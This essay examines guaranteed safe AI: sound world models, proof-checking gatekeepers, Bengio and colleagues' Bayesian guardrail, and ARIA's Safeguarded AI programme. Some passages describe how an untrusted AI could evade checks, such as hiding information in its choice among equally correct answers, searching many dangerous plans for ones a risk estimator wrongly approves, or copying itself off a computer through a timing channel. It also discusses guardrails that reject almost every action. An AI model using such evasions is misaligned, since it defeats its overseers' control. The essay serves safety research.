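Level 5, the extreme form of over-approximation, requires a claim to hold in every possible world. Claims about a system's output alone can meet that standard, such as that a program never prints more than 100 characters, but hardly any claim about harm can. At levels 0 and 1, default closure can enter unnoticed through gaps in the training data. One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might treat a system's sensors at level 5, but they don't expect that rigour for social phenomena.

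The scale ranks models only by safety. A level 4 model could still be so permissive that a verifier approves nothing.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their alternative, nondeterminism, works for a robot in a corridor because people can only move so fast. It works badly for a chatbot because people can react to a sentence in almost any way. The model would have to include readers who respond to harmless advice by hurting someone, so the verifier would reject every answer.

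Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots. She would use it where the science is solid, chaotic dynamics don't dominate, and individual people's choices average out. Total demand on an electricity grid is a good example, although averaging works only while people act independently. In Britain, for example, demand can jump when millions of viewers put the kettle on at half-time.

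### Accurate but not exact

Ammann's main defence is that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof that relies on this limit holds whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49, so the designers don't have to predict the temperature or know exactly how the system started.

She is right, but a bound is easy to make accurate if it can be loose. "Below 5,000 degrees" is accurate too. If the equipment fails at 60 degrees, the limit of 50 proves it safe, but the limit of 5,000 is *vacuous* because it doesn't rule out temperatures that would cause a failure. The dispute is about whether designers can find bounds for complicated settings that are both true and tight enough to use.

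Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the approximation's error. The robot is therefore evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that a sound model can be.

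Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, then it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. However, the AI only has to predict what will happen if it follows one particular plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen under any plan the verifier approves.

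### What the pathogen example guarantees

Ammann's most ambitious example is the check that rejects any virus that might be able to enter human cells. A critic had claimed that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body. Ammann used the example to reply that a verifier doesn't have to predict how ill someone would become if it can show that the virus cannot infect anyone.

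Whether this check is sound depends on the claim. Let I be the set of things that can infect people, H the set of things that can harm them, and N the set that the check rejects. If the model of cell entry is a sound over-approximation, then

I ⊆ N

To protect people from all biological harm, the check would need H ⊆ N. This would follow if infection were the only route to harm (H ⊆ I), but a toxin can poison people without infecting them, and a crop disease can cause a famine. The check therefore over-approximates only one route to harm, and anyone who treats it as a general safety check applies default closure to the others. Ammann claims only that a virus that passes the check would not infect a human.

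Even I ⊆ N depends on the modellers having a complete list of the human proteins that matter, including variants that only some people have, and valid limits on how each one behaves.

To avoid refusing useful gene therapies, Ammann would prepare countermeasures in advance, refuse only therapies that pose threats no countermeasure could stop, and monitor for outbreaks. This would allow more treatments, but safety would then depend on the countermeasures working and arriving in time. Because these are helpful events, a proof has to estimate them cautiously. Ammann acknowledges that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

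### The objection that no code could run

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, but declined to be a co-author. He calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important.

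Ammann partly concedes this in her list of suitable domains. She answers that narrow applications can still matter a great deal. Secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do, and a method that required little enough effort could produce many narrow guarantees.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a commenter made the objection more specific. Suppose an AI writes programs, some of which exploit a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the attacked software's makers. Let a(p) be the world model's description of a program p.

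1. Suppose a harmless program p and an attack q have the same description, so a(p) = a(q).
2. The verifier sees only the descriptions, so it has to give both programs the same verdict.
3. A sound verifier rejects q. It therefore rejects p too.

If the model can't distinguish attacks from safe code at all, no code can run. Making the model more conservative doesn't help, because it lacks information. The commenter concludes that the model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI that writes the programs.

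Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replies that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and that a program will stay within fixed time and memory limits without modelling where its inputs come from. Skalse thinks specifications such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer" might likewise need only modest models.

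For code, Omohundro proposes a *gatekeeper* that accepts a program only if the AI also supplies a proof that the program meets its specification. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, but a small, simple program can check it. The gatekeeper would refuse many harmless programs, but this matters little if the AI can write a version that does the same job and is easier to verify.

The commenter accepts such checks but doubts that a new world model could verify anything important that existing tools can't. The commenter argues that almost anything can influence a safety-related variable through some chain of causes, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything else. Skalse suggests, as a possible example, a detailed model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. An AI that develops drugs could then work under a safety guarantee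 even if it knew much that the model left out.

Skalse's existing examples are all things people design, such as bridges and programs, and the body model doesn't exist yet. Even the specification about copying depends on a list of the ways data can leave a computer. The seL4 proofs left out timing, which turned out to be one of those ways.

Treating the AI itself as untrustworthy adds another constraint, because the AI could hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification equally well, the choice of one can convey ten bits of information. Ammann therefore suggests asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one, or at least limiting how much information the choice can carry. A reader asked her what fraction of economically valuable work has only one correct answer. It may be small, since most schedules, designs and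 programs have many acceptable versions.

### Bounds that are sound but loose

Dalrymple has responded to a different doubt, that a realistic model has too many states for any verifier to handle. He agrees that verifiers have to group states together and that tighter bounds take more computation. But he argues that a finite amount of computation can produce a probability bound that is sound relative to a model with infinitely many states.

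One way to do this is to divide the states into cells. For each cell and action, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving to each other cell. These limits hold for every state in the cell, but they can be useless if the cell is large. In the corridor model with 10 cm sections, some robots in a section enter the next one on the following step and others don't, so the limits are 0 and 1.

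Smaller cells give tighter limits, but their number grows quickly. A model with ten variables and ten intervals for each has 10 billion cells. Halving the width of every interval multiplies this by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and hopes that AI will help find proofs that avoid a uniform grid.

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier does not release the policy. Dalrymple calls this "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly becomes more powerful and escapes control. This is an advantage over default closure, but withholding the policy keeps people safe only if they don't use an unverified system instead.

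### Judging an action by the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works and evaluates each action under the most alarming one that is still plausible.

Each theory gives a probability for every observation and for harm after every action. It also has a *prior*, its probability before any data are seen, and a *posterior*, its probability afterward. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories.

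Suppose a robot has four theories about what lies behind the blind doorway. The figures are illustrative:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a collision at 2 m/s | Smallest α in use here that keeps it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cupboard | 60% | 0.1% | none |
| A storeroom | 30% | 0.5% | none |
| An office | 8% | 4% | 0.1 |
| A school classroom | 2% | 50% | 0.05 |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the cupboard and the storeroom and estimates the risk at 0.5%. With α = 0.05 it also keeps the office, and the estimate rises to 4%. With α = 0.01 it keeps all four, and the estimate is 50%. The average over all the theories, weighted by their posteriors, is about 1.5%. If the designers allow a risk of at most 1%, the robot may pass at 2 m/s only when α is 0.1.

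Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate is usually high enough. Let P\* be the prior of the true theory, and choose a small probability of error δ. If α < δP\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps

The proof has four steps:

1. Let w be the posterior of the true theory. Data can lower w by bad luck, but the expected value of 1/w never rises. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it always lands heads, with a prior of 1/2 for each. After one toss, w is 1/3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. So 1/w becomes 3 or 1 with equal probability, and the average is 2, as before the toss.
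2. A positive quantity whose expected value never rises has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. (For the same reason, a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100.) With probability at least 1 − δ, w therefore always stays above δP\*, which is greater than α.
3. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1. So w is more than α times the combined posterior of the true theory and those above it, and the guardrail keeps the true theory.
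4. The highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is then at least the chance under the true one.

A simpler result holds when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. After enough data, the guardrail can use the single theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. The result gives no bound on how much data is enough, and the assumption about the observations fails if an agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

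Both results assume exact posteriors and require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. If all the robot's candidate theories assume a dry floor but the corridor is wet, none of them is true and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guardrail accounts for uncertainty about which listed theory is true, but it applies default closure to unlisted theories by treating them as false.

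### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with a ten-armed slot machine. Each arm has some of ten possible features. A hidden rule determines which features pay, and each paying feature adds 1 to the arm's average reward. Individual rewards vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 1. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

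There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared several guardrails:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an action | Higher at first, but lower when early explosions cut games short |
| α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
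| Average over all theories | None with a strict limit on risk, frequent with a looser one | With a looser limit, generally lower than for a guardrail that knows the rule |

With intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The limit on risk applies to each action, so it must be much lower than the risk people would accept for a whole game. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be 93%. At 1% per action, it would still be 22%.

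The true rule has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail rejects almost everything.

For example, suppose that on the first turn the machine explodes when the reward is above 4, and an arm has five features. Averaged over all the rules, the chance of an explosion is about 16%. But under some rules all five features add to the reward, which gives an average reward of 5 and an 84% chance of an explosion. Since the rules are still equally likely, a guardrail with α = 0.00005 keeps every one and uses 84%. Trying the arm could show the agent that it is safer than this, but the guardrail blocks the attempt.

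The guarantee doesn't hold for a larger α, and the experiment gives little reason to give up the guarantee. With a large α, the estimate was still too high more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

More data doesn't always reduce the caution either. A theory can match the best one on everything observed so far but predict that the next action will cause a disaster. The observations so far can't change the ratio between the two theories' posteriors, so whether the guardrail keeps the disaster theory depends entirely on its prior. The commenter who raised the zero-day objection had worried about such overcaution, asking, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem and suggest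 that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The designers therefore still have to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the robot may ignore it. They do this by choosing the priors and α, much as they would by choosing a budget of uncertainty. The guardrail improves on a fixed budget because evidence can rule out many of the alarming theories without anyone having to judge each one.

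Another open problem is that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, which may be acceptable for plans drawn at random. An agent that searches through a million dangerous plans would still find about 100 that pass, and if dangerous plans bring the highest rewards, it would tend to choose one of those. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then greatly understate the risk.

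### What ARIA's programme has produced

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA-funded projects would serve as tests. ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024. It aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

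The 22 theory projects in Ammann's programme are supposed to provide languages that can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Nine teams joined the applications part of the programme in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan has since changed. ARIA had set aside £18m for an organisation that would train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, but it cancelled this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the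 existing ones finish.

In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. This weakens the argument that a flop is harmless, because if powerful AI is available without a gatekeeper, a policy that never leaves its box protects nobody from it.

Ammann's programme is now spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the call for proposals, Ammann asked for production-grade software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting how much they attempt.

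HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. It put verified components, including seL4, on real machines such as a helicopter that carried people, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and the current programme is betting that AI can change this.

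Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle much of the dispute. Over-approximation already works for software, as Astrée demonstrated, and even the commenter who thought the world model unworkable accepted formal checks on code. The harder claim is about models of physical and social surroundings, where ARIA has less to show. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications. It is now working with companies to build and test the applications. ARIA hasn't reported what share of decisions a verifier has been able to approve.

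Much of the hope in the thesis rests on *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A *Lyapunov function*, for example, assigns each state a number that never rises while the system runs. If the number starts below 10 and every dangerous state has a number above 10, the system can never reach a dangerous state. AI could search for such functions, and a small, trusted program could check them. The thesis also points to an April 2026 paper on Lyapunov functions by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects. They use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine the functions for separate components, which might let engineers assemble a large verified model from small ones.

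If proofs took less work, verifiers could use more detailed models and raise fewer false alarms, but the models would still differ from the world. For subjects such as climate and epidemiology, where scientists are unsure what causes what, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. That is a reasonable goal, but a consistent model can still leave out the event that matters, so checking consistency would not support the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues originally described.

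### What would settle the dispute

Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds predict different results from building a verified controller for a realistic domain. A fair trial would use a job that an ordinary controller already does well, such as scheduling deliveries for a hospital. The designers would publish their world model, specification and assumptions beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them after a failure.

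The trial would have to measure usefulness by results. A verifier can approve 99% of decisions if most of them are to do nothing, and a refusal matters little if the AI finds another way to do the job. If the ordinary controller saves a hospital £1m a year and the verified one saves £700,000, the verified controller keeps 70% of the benefit, however many proposals the verifier refused.

Researchers would also have to count the harmful failures among approved decisions. As with the fleet of robots, they would need about 300,000 approved decisions without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. When a failure occurs, they should establish whether a stated assumption was false, the model lacked a variable, the specification permitted the harm, or the verifier made an error.

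| Benefit kept | Failures after approval | Who would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Very few | Ammann, for this domain |
| Almost none | Very few | Hatfield-Dodds, because the bounds are sound but vacuous |
| Most | Many | Hatfield-Dodds, because the designers made the system useful by assuming too much |

In the trial, a capable AI that is rewarded for performance should propose the decisions, because random proposals would rarely exploit errors in the model. The trial should also include a controller that relies on a good hazard list and a monitor. If that controller kept as much of the benefit as the one using over-approximation and failed no more often, the extra work of over-approximation would have gained nothing in that domain.

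One successful trial wouldn't show that the method works elsewhere. Hospital deliveries depend on people, but mostly in ways that past records describe. A stronger test would use a setting where people change their behaviour in response to the AI, because the assumptions that keep a model useful are most likely to fail there. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and the thesis leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.
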